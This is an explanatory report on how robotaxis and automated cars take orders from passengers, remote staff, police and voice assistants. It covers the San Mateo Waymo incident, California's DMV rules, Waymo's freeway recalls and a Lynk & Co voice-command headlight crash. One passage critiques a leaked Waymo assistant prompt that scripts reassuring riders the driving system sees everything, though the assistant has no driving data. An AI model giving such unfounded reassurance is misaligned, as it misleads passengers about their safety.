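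IT之家's *特斯拉Cybercab应急操控方案曝光* (2026) describes the Cybercab's on-screen joystick as a way to reposition the car at low speed and adjust its place in a charging bay. Tsui's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* (2026) presents it as a control for emergencies. Neither gives a maximum speed, and it is not publicly known whether Tesla's 10 mph cap on remote driving also applies to the joystick.

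The car may not have responded because Tesla had locked passengers out, or because a door was open. 快科技's *特斯拉Cybercab中控屏内置虚拟方向盘 可手动驾驶* (2026) noted that Skrzypczak's screen also displayed a prompt to close the door. One of the side cameras appeared to be stuck on an old image from a charging station, so anyone steering by it could have hit a person standing beside the car.

Some manual control is useful, because a broken-down Cybercab without one may need a tow truck to move a few metres. But hiding the screen is weak protection. The car should require a worker's credentials, check that its cameras are live, and disable the joystick while a paying passenger is aboard. Passengers should not get the control even in an emergency, because Tesla cannot know whether they can drive or are sober. NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the Cybercab complies with safety rules on 4 September, three days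 before the video, and could ask Tesla to demonstrate these checks.

### The teenagers in San Mateo

At about 2:10 p.m. on 6 July 2026, a Waymo representative called the police in San Mateo, California, to report that two passengers were shooting out of one of its cars. The caller also described them as intoxicated, according to police spokesperson Jeanine Luna, quoted in *Waymo calls San Mateo police on teens for drinking, shooting toy guns* (Phan, 2026). *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns* (KTVU, 2026) reports that staff described a black firearm that the passengers raised, lowered and hid from passers-by, and said they had seen it recoil.

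The passengers were 15-year-old boys. The gun was a toy that fired soft water beads, and somebody appeared to have painted over it.

The car only drove into a shopping centre's car park and stayed there. Software may have alerted the company. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) reports that, according to police, Waymo's systems had detected behaviour that triggered a safety response, but Luna told Phan that she wasn't sure how the company had found out.

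Waymo staff watched the cabin live, updated the police, had the car pull into the car park and disabled it. They also told the boys that the car was having trouble, which Luna called a "ruse" that gave officers time to get into position. Staff didn't need remote steering to have complete authority over the trip, because they could change the car's destination and then prevent it from moving.

Reports conflict on whether the boys could leave. 97.1 The River's *Waymo car delivers misbehaving teens to California police* said the vehicle remotely prevented them from getting out. Luna told the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo* (2026), that they "were not locked in and had every ability to exit the vehicle". Her account is closer to the events and matches Waymo's description of its door handles, so the doors probably opened from the inside.

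But the boys had a false reason to stay. Waymo advises riders whose trip stops unexpectedly to stay belted in the car until support contacts them, so passengers who believed the story and followed that advice would have waited for the police. Waymo did not answer questions about whether it had told the boys it was pulling the car over.

Officers treated the call as a report of a firearm. 404 Media's *Cops Say Waymo Snitched on Teens for Allegedly Drinking* describes a police video in which several officers approach with guns drawn. Some carried stun guns, and they brought a dog. Nobody was hurt, and the police released the boys to their parents while the district attorney considered charges.

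Waymo had good reason to act, because its staff believed that drunk passengers were firing a gun from a moving car. A human taxi driver who believed the same would be right to pull over and call the police. Stopping in a car park may also have kept the confrontation away from traffic. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Neuman that watching passengers through a camera is like a taxi driver watching them in the mirror.

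The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a driver in the same car might have heard that the gun was a toy, or asked. The remote staff had pictures and mistook the toy for a real gun, and their description brought armed officers to two children. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, pointed out that people think a car is private when nobody else is in it. Mehta, in *When Your Self-driving Cab Calls the Cops on You*, notes that riders may have consented to the cameras by accepting terms that most of them never read closely. Alessandro Acquisti of MIT worried that companies might use a duty to report crimes as a pretext for collecting data indiscriminately.

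A company should be able to end a ride, choose a safe place to stop and call the police. Only the police should decide to detain someone. Staff should never lock passengers in, and they should not invent a fault to keep them there. They could say only that the ride has ended and that someone will be in touch. If a passenger really has a gun, this might protect people less than a convincing lie would, which is the best argument for lying. But riders who have read about San Mateo may later disbelieve a true message that their car has a fault and they should stay inside, even if it has stopped on a motorway.

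### Children

Waymo's minimum age for riding alone is 18 in most places. Its FAQs allow teen accounts for ages 13 to 17 in the Phoenix and Nashville areas, while its rider rules list only Phoenix, with a minimum age of 14. Neither includes San Mateo, so the boys should not have been alone in the car. Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Rules* also require a rider to be 18 to book or travel alone, allow guests of 13 to 17 with a parent's consent, and exclude younger children.

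Some children will ride alone anyway. A child should be able to make the car pull over, because a child can smell smoke or feel sick as well as an adult can. Deciding what should happen next is harder, because an adult can choose to get out at an unfamiliar corner, but a nine-year-old needs someone to stay on the line, call a parent and perhaps send a field worker. If the car has stopped safely, staff can ask the child to wait inside, but the door handle should still work in case of fire.

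Parents may reasonably control the destination of a child's trip, but they should not be able to remotely cancel the child's request to stop, because they can't see what prompted it.

Age checks can also go wrong. *Waymo Is Trying to Crack Down on Solo Kids in Driverless Cars* describes Nicholas Fleischhauer, a 35-year-old engineer whose car connected him to support about five minutes into a ride so that a worker could ask his age. The question is a minor inconvenience for an adult, but ending the ride because someone looks young would be much more disruptive, so the car should keep going until staff have an answer.

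### Drunk and sleeping riders

Carrying people who should not drive is one of the best uses of a robotaxi. The San Mateo police wrote that driving impaired would have made things "so much worse". Waymo forbids drinking in the car, but someone who got drunk beforehand should be able to choose a destination and ask to stop like anyone else. The main risk is that they get out somewhere unsafe. If a drunk passenger asks to stop on a motorway and nothing is wrong with the car, it should take the next exit before stopping.

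A sleeping passenger can't give orders and may look unconscious from outside. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) opens with Ditto Kasendar, who fell asleep on the ride home from a birthday party and woke to Los Angeles firefighters opening the door and asking if he was all right.

Firefighters should not be called out just to wake a sleeping passenger, but a passenger who does not respond might have had a stroke or an overdose, and a few minutes could matter. The car could first play a loud announcement and call the rider's phone. If neither works, a member of staff should speak through the cabin speakers and check the camera for movement, then call 911 if there is still no response. Tesla already promises to call 911 if its car detects a collision and nobody aboard answers. If the car has a screen facing the pavement, it could show worried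 passers-by a message that staff are on the line.

### Owners and disagreeing passengers

When the passenger owns the car, some of the company's reasons for refusing an order no longer apply. An owner may accept a longer wait, a dirty seat or a worn tyre. The same speed limits and traffic rules should still apply, since the risk to other people does not change.

An owner can also control passengers from a distance, as with the family collected from the airport in SAE International's example. A reasonable rule is that the owner decides where the car may go, while anyone inside may stop it and get out. The family could then walk to a restaurant even if the owner didn't allow the car to take them there. Without the right to stop the car and get out, an abusive partner could use an app to take someone home against their will.

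Waymo and Tesla forbid booking a robotaxi for somebody else, which avoids part of this problem because the person who booked should be aboard and can settle the destination. But one passenger might press "Pull Over" when another wants to go on. Waymo lets the rider cancel the request, which is useful after an accidental press but could also let a man overrule a woman who is trying to get away from him.

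When two or more people are aboard, the cancellation of a stop request should not take effect until staff have spoken to them, and the car should keep looking for a place to stop in the meantime. Zoox could do this easily because its staff already call to confirm, and each seat has its own touchscreen, so the company could tell which passenger made the request. Staff should ask that passenger first and should not take anyone else's answer as consent. If the request was a mistake, the trip is delayed by a minute or two.

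## Obeying police, firefighters and people directing traffic

A police officer can overrule everyone inside a robotaxi, but the order has to reach a person or system that can act on it. A raised hand is usually enough to stop a human driver. For driverless cars, companies and regulators have added other channels, each reaching a different part of the operation.

| Channel | What receives the order | California's requirement for robotaxis | Main weakness |
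|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures, lights and signs | The ADS | The ADS must respond to emergency vehicles and first responders as traffic law requires | The ADS may misread the person or lose sight of them |
| Voice device at the car | Remote staff | An official reaches staff within 30 seconds | The official has to be near the car |
| Emergency telephone line | Remote staff | Staff pick up within 30 seconds | Staff may not be able to see who is calling |
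| Message closing an area | The company, for its whole fleet | The company directs its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes | Cars inside still need time to get out |
| Physical control | The car's own controls | Optional, but police and firefighters must be able to use any override system | The official needs training and access |

Gestures and flashing lights are the only channel quick enough to direct a moving car. At 65 mph, a car travels more than half a mile in the 30 seconds staff are allowed for answering the phone. The other channels mainly help with cars that have already stopped or have not yet arrived. If the ADS misreads an officer in moving traffic, remote staff will probably find out too late to correct it.

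### California's deadlines

The California DMV put its main emergency requirements in section 227.42, which governs permits for driverless testing. These requirements implement AB 1777, a 2024 law that the legislature passed after San Francisco's public safety officials raised concerns, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). In August 2023, Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine.

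Since 1 July 2026, a company that applies for one of these permits, renews it or changes its terms has had to certify several things about its vehicles under 10,001 pounds, a class that includes robotaxis:

- **Contact.** Officials can reach staff within 30 seconds, by telephone or through a voice device at the car. Those staff must have "situational awareness" of the vehicle, so an ordinary call centre would not do.
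- **Staff powers.** Remote staff can immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs.
- **Closed areas.** Within two minutes of an official's message, the company directs its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The closure lasts as long as the official specifies.
- **Override.** If the car has an override system, police and firefighters can use it to immobilise or move the car when an emergency requires it. The company must train them.

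The DMV joined the three staff powers with "or", so a company might argue that it complies if its staff can only immobilise a car. The Assembly's summary of AB 1777 lists immobilising a car and moving it as separate items, which suggests that the legislature wanted both. A company should provide both either way, because immobilising a car does little to help a fire crew stuck behind it.

The two-minute limit applies to sending the direction. A car in the middle of the area then has to drive out, and at 25 mph it covers about 0.8 miles in two minutes. For the first few minutes of a shooting or a gas leak, officers at the edge of the area will still depend on the cars responding correctly to their gestures. Sierra Daily News reported that a company whose cars violate the closure may face permit restrictions or suspension.

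Agencies also have to set this up before an emergency. Once an agency gives notice that it wants to send these messages, the company has 30 business days to provide the information the agency needs, so a fire department that first asks during a wildfire may not be able to use the system for that fire.

California does not require autonomous vehicles to have an override system. Its rule on who may use one lists police and firefighters but not medics, although the DMV counts medics as emergency officials elsewhere. An ambulance crew blocked by a robotaxi may therefore have to call the company and wait for staff to move the vehicle.

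Physical control matters most when the car cannot do what the official wants. During a grass fire beside Interstate 280 in August 2025, the highway patrol had traffic reverse on the freeway, but a Waymo could not, according to Machine Herald (2026), which summarised reporting by TechCrunch. A remote assistant called 911, and an officer spent about 30 minutes moving the car to a car park. Better gesture recognition would not have solved this, because the car could not perform the manoeuvre.

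When a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and somebody has to drive or retrieve it, the company must now tell the DMV how long the car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. Previously, the DMV learned about these cases only from social media and the news.

### Plans for first responders

Each company must also publish a First Responder Interaction Plan. The plan explains how to approach the car, tell whether the ADS is engaged, cut the power and check whether anyone is inside. It also shows where rescuers can safely cut into the car. Crews must be able to use the plan to clear the car from the road, with or without help from remote staff.

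The company gives the plan's web address to local police, fire and medical agencies at least ten business days before testing begins. It also has to train first responders and review the plan every year, taking account of incidents. But a firefighter who arrives at a burning car is unlikely to remember which company's plan shows where to cut, so the few instructions crews need in the first minute should be on the car itself.

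Texas relies more heavily on such plans. SB 2807, a 2025 law implemented in 2026, requires companies to get state authorisation to run commercial vehicles with nobody aboard. They must give the Department of Public Safety a plan explaining how to reach a support specialist, how to remove and tow the vehicle, and how to tell that it is driving itself. The statute sets no 30-second limit for answering and has no equivalent of California's two-minute area closure. Texas police can still ask a company to keep its cars away from a fire, but a company that took 20 minutes to respond would not miss a statutory deadline.

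### Trucks at a traffic stop

California's rule for heavy trucks is stricter about who may lift an order. During a traffic stop or inspection, every remote assistant and remote driver must obey the officer's commands and must not cause the truck to move unless an officer tells them to. A dispatcher with a late delivery or an assistant who thinks the officer has finished may not release the truck.

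This rule binds people, and the company must separately certify that the ADS can recognise and comply with officers and inspectors during an inspection. That certification does not mention traffic stops. A stopped truck's ADS might assess the shoulder as too narrow and start moving to a better place while an officer is walking round the trailer. The company should therefore lock the ADS in place for the whole stop, until the officer permits its release. Section 227.42 has no matching rule for robotaxis, although an officer beside a small car needs the same protection.

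### The roadblock on Interstate 280

When police need to clear a stretch of freeway, for example to remove debris, they may use a rolling roadblock, also called a traffic break. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes how a patrol car turns on its lights and zigzags slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. No sign shows the new speed limit. Drivers who have never seen a traffic break usually work out that they should stay back.

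In early November 2026, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in the San Francisco Bay Area tried to pass police who were blocking traffic. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that it briefly drove on to the shoulder before the police blocked that too. Nobody was hurt, but officers block traffic this way to protect people on foot in the road ahead, who may believe that no vehicles are coming.

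Waymo has not explained publicly how its ADS interpreted the patrol cars. It may have treated them as slow, erratic vehicles and tried to get clear of them. Waymo had reported a related fault in July, when it recalled its cars for entering freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the car failed to recognise the zone, or it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". In the second case, better recognition of cones would not be enough, because the car would still wrongly put avoiding other hazards ahead of obeying the closure. A car should obey a police roadblock regardless of other hazards, unless it is about to hit somebody.

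The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported that three Waymos entered a construction closure on Route 101 the day before the roadblock incident. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The restriction covers both its commercial and its driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

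The DMV said it imposed the ban because Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones with workers in them, which it called an "imminent hazard". Its rules define an imminent hazard as a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation can finish, so the DMV could act before anyone was hurt. The roadblock was one of two incidents it singled out, but the ban is weak evidence of how it would treat a company for disobeying the police once.

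The DMV also imposed the ban under a power it had only recently gained. Under the 2018 rules, its only formal penalty was to suspend or revoke a permit, which may be why it rarely did so. The April 2026 rules let it restrict a service's use of one type of road while the rest of the service keeps running.

Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations before they can return to California freeways, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and it also stopped freeway trips in its other cities. This was the second halt to its California freeway rides in 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

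Waymo then recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars over incidents involving closed freeway lanes. Rivers reports that the recall filing lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. At the end of November, Waymo had no permanent fix and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

### An officer hidden from view

On the same day, Waymo filed another recall, over how its cars behave at junctions where a person is directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and then something temporarily hid the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo had finished updating its cars on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

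A human driver whom an officer has told to wait keeps waiting when a bus passes between them. An ADS that acts only on what its cameras currently detect would stop following the instruction once the bus hid the officer. The ADS needs to remember the instruction and where the officer was standing, and should drop the instruction only when an officer gives a new signal or has clearly stopped directing traffic, so that the traffic lights apply again.

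This creates a smaller problem when the officer leaves without signalling to anyone. If the car hasn't seen the officer for about a minute, it should send a request to remote staff, who can use its cameras to look for other officers and check whether cross traffic is obeying the lights. The delay alone should not release the car from the officer's instruction.

Junctions where police are directing traffic can be confusing even when the car stops. In Austin in May 2026, a Waymo stopped at one, waited for the cross traffic to clear and drove in. An officer had directed another car in from the side. The Waymo slowed to yield, but the two collided at about 8 mph and both needed towing, according to Waymo's account in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026). Nobody reported an injury. Waymo does not state in that account whether an officer had signalled its car to go. If none had,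 the car did not have permission to enter, even though the cross traffic had cleared.

### Telling an officer from an impostor

A robotaxi company gains little by requiring proof of identity before its cars obey a signal to stop, since almost anyone can already stop one by standing in front of it. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Ignoring a real officer could also kill someone, while obeying a fake one usually delays the car by a few minutes.

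An order to move deserves more suspicion than an order to stop. Someone in a reflective jacket could cause a crash by waving a car through a red light, or could wave it into an alley and rob the passenger. A uniform alone is weak evidence, since anybody can buy something similar. The ADS can also look for a patrol car with its lights on, cones across the road, and a person standing where an officer would stand. It can check how other drivers respond too, because it is much harder to fool all the drivers at a junction than one automated car.

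If the evidence is poor, the car can stay where it is while staff speak to the person through the voice device, ask for a name and agency, and check the answer with the local dispatch centre. This may take a minute or two, which is acceptable for a detour but too long if a fire is spreading towards the car. In that case staff should move the car first, if the cameras show the fire and the way out is clear.

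The telephone line is easier to abuse. Section 227.42 requires the company to publish its plan, including the emergency number, but does not prescribe a way to verify callers. Staff could immobilise a stationary car at once on a caller's word and verify the caller afterwards. Before moving a car or letting a stranger drive it, they should call back through the agency's own switchboard. If the caller claims to be standing beside the car, staff can ask them to raise an arm and check for it on the cameras.

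A false message closing an area could strand hundreds of passengers and clear a district of robotaxis. The six weeks a company spends setting up an agency to send these messages are a good time to issue the agency's credentials. After that, the company should act immediately on any properly signed message and phone the agency to confirm it. But if one account suddenly closes ten neighbourhoods, a supervisor should check before the whole fleet reacts, even though the two-minute deadline leaves very little time.

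### Road workers and helpful strangers

Hogan asks what happens if the person waving a car through a red light is not a police officer. California law is fairly clear about road workers. Section 21367 of the Vehicle Code, which the DMV lists among the statutes underlying section 227.42, makes it unlawful to disobey a person directing traffic at authorised roadworks. That authority covers only the traffic around the works, so a worker cannot use it to order a passenger out of the car or send the whole fleet elsewhere.

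The ADS should therefore obey a worker holding a stop sign beside cones and machinery almost as readily as it would obey an officer. A worker's jacket is much weaker evidence of authority when no roadworks are visible.

A civilian who directs traffic after a crash generally has no authority to do so, but usually has information that the car lacks. The ADS should treat a bystander's frantic "stop" gesture as a warning and slow down or stop. It can treat "come on" as a sign that the way may be clear, but should go only if its own sensors confirm this and the move is legal, so a stranger's wave is not a reason to cross a red light. If the lights are working and the stranger is standing in the middle of the junction, the car should wait and request help.

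### When two officials disagree

Suppose a firefighter has told a robotaxi to stay put because a hose runs in front of its wheels, and a police officer who cannot see the hose waves it forward to let an ambulance through. The car should stay where it is while remote staff tell the officer about the hose. Neither official has to outrank the other, because the conflict arises from the officer not seeing the hose.

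Two officials will sometimes still disagree once they both know the facts. American emergency services normally put one person, the incident commander, in charge of a scene. Remote staff should ask who that is rather than choose between the officials from a control room several hundred miles away. Until the commander decides, the car should normally stay still, since moving is harder to undo. The exception is when staying still is dangerous, for example on a railway crossing.

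A remote dispatcher and an officer at the scene can also give conflicting orders. For example, a dispatcher might close six blocks, and an officer at the edge might wave a robotaxi in to collect a resident who cannot walk. The officer knows more about that street, but the dispatcher knows why the area is closed. A sensible rule would let the officer authorise one trip by one car after staff have checked with the dispatcher, and would keep every other car out.

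### Orders that would endanger someone

An officer may lawfully direct traffic in ways that the usual rules forbid. Section 2410 of California's Vehicle Code lets highway patrol officers direct traffic as conditions require in an emergency, regardless of the rest of the code. An automated driving system therefore must not refuse an order to cross a red light or drive on the wrong side of the road just because doing so breaks a traffic rule.

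An autonomous vehicle should delay obeying an officer if obeying immediately would cause a collision. If an officer waves the car forward without noticing a cyclist, the car should wait for the cyclist to pass and then go. Officers make this mistake with human drivers too, and no officer wants the driver to hit the cyclist. The car should show that it is waiting on purpose, perhaps with a message on an outside speaker, because an officer may mistake an unexplained pause for a malfunction and walk in front of the car.

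Hogan raises a harder case, in which the police divert a robotaxi on to a freeway where it is not allowed to drive. Since 11 November this could happen to any Waymo in California. A heavy truck may use roads normally closed to it when first responders direct it there, but section 227.42 gives robotaxis no similar exception. The officer at the ramp probably doesn't know about the ban, and a car that stops there will block everyone behind it. The ADS should pull aside before the ramp and contact staff, who can ask the officer for another route. If a fire is approaching from behind, the ADS should take the freeway slowly and leave at the next exit. The rules let the ADS depart from traffic law when safety requires it, but the DMV should clarify whether it may also depart from a permit restriction.

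### Limits on police control of an occupied car

Ordinary traffic orders need no new legal limits, because an officer who closes a street or holds a line of cars treats a robotaxi's passengers like everyone else. That reasoning doesn't apply when the police use the car to hold or deliver a particular person, as they did with Waymo's help in San Mateo.

California's rules let police use an override system only as necessary to respond to an emergency, which the DMV defines as a sudden, unexpected event that demands immediate action. Section 227.42 does not set this condition for requests made through remote staff. An officer who wanted to question a passenger about a burglary last month could not justify using the override, but could telephone the company and ask it to immobilise the car.

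The US Constitution gives passengers some protection. In Brendlin v. California (2007), the Supreme Court held that a traffic stop seizes the passengers as well as the driver, so a passenger can challenge the stop in court. But if the car pulls over with a message about a technical fault, the passenger may never learn that the police requested the stop, and so would not know to challenge it.

A company should require a warrant or a stated emergency before it stops or redirects a car so that police can reach a particular passenger. It should record the officer's name and reason, and tell the passenger who ordered the stop as soon as that is safe. The police may object that a kidnapper could escape while staff wait for a warrant. The emergency exception covers that case. An officer could abuse the exception, and staff on the telephone have no good way to tell, but a court could at least use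 the recorded name to question the officer later.

Driving passengers to a police station against their will needs stricter control than stopping the car, because it uses the taxi to detain and transport them. Outside an emergency, a judge should have to approve it in advance. If officers need the passengers to stay in the car once it has stopped, they should give that order in person, because the company's staff should never lock anyone in.

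## Turning spoken orders into driving actions

A police officer who telephones a robotaxi company reaches a person who can work out what the officer means. When a passenger tells the car to "pull in behind that van", software has to interpret this within a few seconds, as the car approaches the van. Companies differ widely in how much influence they give this software over the driving. Some assistants can only talk and adjust cabin settings, others can also pass on a short list of requests, and some driving models take words as a direct input.

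### From sentence to manoeuvre

Suppose the passenger is in a robotaxi travelling at 25 mph. Eight steps have to succeed before the car stops where she wants.

| Step | What the software has to do | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the speech | Turn sound into words | It misses the "don't" in "don't pull in behind that van" |
| Decide whether it is an order | Separate orders from conversation | She was giving directions to a friend on the phone |
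| Identify the speaker | Work out who spoke and what they may order | The voice came from a film on somebody's tablet |
| Link the words to the road | Match "that van" to one object | There are two vans, and it picks the wrong one |
| Choose an action | Turn "pull in" into a manoeuvre | The van is moving, and the car merges behind it instead of parking |
| Check the action | Test for space, traffic and legality | The gap is long enough but is part of a bus stop |
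| Confirm it | Tell her the plan and let her correct it | She says "yes" to her friend, and the car takes it as agreement |
| Carry it out | Drive to the place and stop | The van leaves, and the car drives on without telling her |

Errors accumulate even when each step is reliable. If each of the eight steps succeeds 99% of the time and the failures are unrelated, all eight succeed 0.99⁸ of the time, or about 92%, so about one order in 13 fails. A supplier's advertised 99% accuracy in speech recognition covers only the first row of the table.

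Most cars avoid much of the trouble in the second row by having people signal before they give an order. In Waymo's newest vehicles the passenger presses an icon, and a Tesla owner can say "Hey Grok". This works well for changing the temperature but badly for a shout of "stop", because a frightened passenger is unlikely to press an icon first. A car could listen continuously for a few emergency words, process the sound on board without storing it, and treat each word as a request to pull over that the passenger can cancel. It would sometimes react to a film or a joke, but a needless pull-over takes only a minute or two.

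A car can use microphones near each seat to locate a speaker, compare the voice with a stored recording, and check the booking app to see whose trip it is. A robotaxi has no recordings of most guests, so the seat is usually the best clue to who spoke. The speaker's identity matters more for a new destination than for a request to stop, which anyone aboard may make. People can forge spoken commands as well as written ones, so a familiar voice should never be enough to authorize an order that could hurt someone.

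The fourth step, which researchers call grounding, is to match the passenger's words to the scene. The word "that" usually comes with a glance or a pointing finger, which a microphone can't pick up. The scene also changes while the passenger speaks. At 25 mph the car covers about 22 metres in two seconds, so the van that was nearest when she started speaking may be behind her when she finishes. The software should match her words to the scene as it was when she began. Roy, Perisetla, Shriram and colleagues (2024) built *doScenes*, a dataset for studying this problem. It adds written instructions to recordings of real driving and marks which instructions refer to something in the scene.

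The sixth step can catch a dangerous manoeuvre, but not a misunderstood order that leads to a safe one. The car may pass every check for space and traffic and still park behind the wrong van. Only the passenger knows that it is the wrong van, which is the main reason to tell her the plan before the car carries it out.

### An assistant with almost no say in the driving

Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) introduced a voice assistant for its new Ojai vehicles in July. The assistant, which runs on Google's Gemini AI model, can set the air conditioning, find a coffee shop, explain a monument or pass on a spoken request to pull over. It otherwise has no control over the car's movement or route, and it has no access to live driving data.

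In August, Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) described the assistant as operating "entirely independently" of the driving system. This slightly overstates the separation, since a spoken request can lead to the car pulling over. But the assistant can't see the road, so it could not identify "that van" even if it parsed the sentence correctly.

Before the launch, a software researcher found the assistant's draft system prompt in the code of Waymo's app. The prompt, which is the standing text that sets out how a language model should behave, ran to more than 1,200 lines, according to Wong's *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here's the System Prompt*. Waymo's spokesperson said at the time that some of the features in development might never reach riders. The draft is still a useful example because few companies publish this much detail about how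 their assistants should treat a request.

The draft gave the assistant 12 tools, or functions the model can trigger. They covered the cabin lights, music tracks, temperature, fan, current location and calls to rider support. None changed the route or moved the car. If a rider asked to go faster, the assistant had to reply that it could not control the speed. It could offer the arrival time instead.

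As with the limits on Waymo's remote staff, the assistant's missing tools protect the passenger better than a written instruction does, so it makes sense for an engineer who wants to know what an assistant can do to read its list of tools before its prompt.

The draft was much weaker on requests to stop. If a rider said "stop here" while the car was moving, the assistant would suggest editing the drop-off in the app, or pressing the on-screen "Pullover" button if the stop was urgent. If a rider asked "Can I get out now?" on the way to the destination, it would say they could once the car had stopped there. Both replies would be reasonable for an impatient rider, but a rider having an asthma attack might use the same words.

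The assistant handled the word "stop" on its own even less well. Waymo had listed it with "turn off" and "end conversation" as a way to close the assistant, so the assistant replied by explaining which button would end the chat. A passenger who shouted "stop" because the car was heading for a flooded underpass would have heard the same explanation. When the car is moving, the assistant should interpret "stop" as an order to stop the car unless there is good evidence that the passenger means something else.

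The launched assistant accepts a spoken request to pull over, so Waymo has fixed at least part of this problem. But the company did not say in its announcement which phrases count as a request, and a rider in trouble may not use the words "pull over".

Another rule covered nervous remarks such as "that seems close". The assistant was to acknowledge the rider's feeling and explain that the driving system sees all around the vehicle. This is kind, and the system probably has seen the object, but the assistant can't know that because it has no driving data. If the rider has noticed a cable hanging across the road, her remark never reaches the driving system, and the reply may discourage her from pressing a button. It would be more honest for the assistant to say that it can't see the road, and to offer to connect her to support or to pull over.

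For requests with several parts, the draft also required the assistant to do whatever it could with its tools first and then explain how the rider could do the rest. If a rider said "make it cooler and pull over, I'm going to be sick", the assistant would have adjusted the air conditioning before mentioning the pull-over button. An assistant with any link to the driving should deal with the most urgent part first.

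The draft required the assistant to admit when a tool had failed and point to the manual control, rather than claim, for example, that the lights were now on. This rule deserves wider use. It matters much more for driving requests, because a passenger who hears "pulling over now" will stop looking for the button.

### A fixed menu

In the second design, the assistant turns the passenger's sentence into one of a few requests and passes it to the driving system, much as if the passenger had tapped a screen. Waymo's version has only one such spoken request, which is to pull over.

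The list of commands a car's voice assistant can carry out can grow quickly, as Tesla's Grok shows. When Tesla added Grok in July 2025, it could not control any vehicle functions, as Electrek noted. An update at the end of 2025 let it "add and edit navigation destinations", according to release notes reproduced by TeslaMagz. In July 2026 Tesla added control of phone calls, music, climate and the glovebox.

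Within a year, Tesla's Grok went from an assistant that could only talk to one that could influence where the car goes. A Tesla help page said that Grok issued no commands to the vehicle, which was accurate at first but became outdated. Anyone assessing a car's assistant should check the latest release notes, and a company should repeat its safety review whenever it gives the assistant a new action.

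The menu's weakness is that it drops any detail it has no option for. "Pull in behind that van" becomes just "pull over", and the car may stop 100 metres further on. That is safe, but a passenger with a heavy suitcase may think the car has ignored her. The assistant should tell her what it has dropped, for example by saying it will stop nearby but can't choose the exact place.

In return, engineers can test the menu thoroughly. If it has 12 items and the car can be in ten relevant states, such as parked, in a tunnel or on a motorway, there are 120 combinations to check. People will say unexpected things to the assistant, but the driving system will receive only requests from the menu. This protection works only if every item is safe in every state where the assistant can trigger it.

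### The headlights that went out

On 25 February 2026, a Lynk & Co Z20 hit a highway guardrail in China after its headlights went out. The voice system had misinterpreted a command to turn off the interior reading lights, according to Caixin Global's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026). The Z20 is an electric SUV from a brand owned by the Chinese carmaker Geely, and a human was driving it.

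City News Service reported that the highway was unlit and that the voice software, Flyme Auto 2.0, interpreted the request to turn off the reading light as applying to all the lights. Someone in the car then tried to turn the headlights back on by voice. The system responded that it could not complete the operation, and the car crashed, according to InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed*. Most reports attribute the first command to the driver, but Gasgoo's *When Voice Can Turn Off Headlights, Who Controls Safety?* (2026) attributes it to a passenger.

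Mu Jun, deputy general manager of Lynk & Co's sales company, apologised the next day and confirmed that a voice command had mistakenly turned off the headlights of a moving Z20, as Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving* (2026) reported. The company sent its cars a software update. Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026) quotes Mu as saying that, while the car is moving, the driver can now turn off the headlights only by hand.

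The car seems to have recognized the words correctly but selected the wrong action. Checking that action before carrying it out would have caught the mistake whatever its cause, because there is almost never a good reason to turn off the headlights on a dark highway. Lynk & Co's fix stops voice commands from turning off the headlights while the car is moving, so it works for any wording and doesn't require better speech understanding.

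InsideEVs reported that owners of other cars, made by Zeekr and Deepal, soon found they could turn off the headlights with the broad command "turn off all lights". Better understanding of speech would not have been enough to prevent this, because the cars did exactly what the words meant. The owners' tests were informal, but this behaviour is easy to test.

Other makers already restricted the headlight command. Tesla's cars prompted the driver to park first and Xiaomi's required the car to be in Park, according to Internet Info Agency's *Multiple Smart Car Brands Exposed for Voice-Activated Headlight Malfunction* (2026). Gasgoo found that some of Lynk & Co's own models refused the command while in Drive. It describes a check that rejects the command or requires a second confirmation, based on the car's speed, whether it is moving and whether it is dark. Gasgoo attributes the difference to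 some teams building this check and others skipping it.

The failure to turn the lights back on may have been the more serious fault. A wrong command that the driver can reverse within a second is frightening, but a driver on an unlit road needs the lights back at once. Turning on the headlights is a protective order, and a car should obey it immediately, whether it is given by voice or by hand. Some owners told Gasgoo that holding the high-beam lever would force the lights on, but a driver who doesn't already know this is unlikely to discover it in the dark.

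Zhang Xiang, who leads an association of vehicle engineers, told Global Times that the case reflected a stage in the development of smart cars rather than a failure of product quality. He expected voice recognition to need five to ten years or longer to mature. He may be right, but carmakers can add the missing check before then, because it is a simple rule about speed and headlights. The company added it within about a day.

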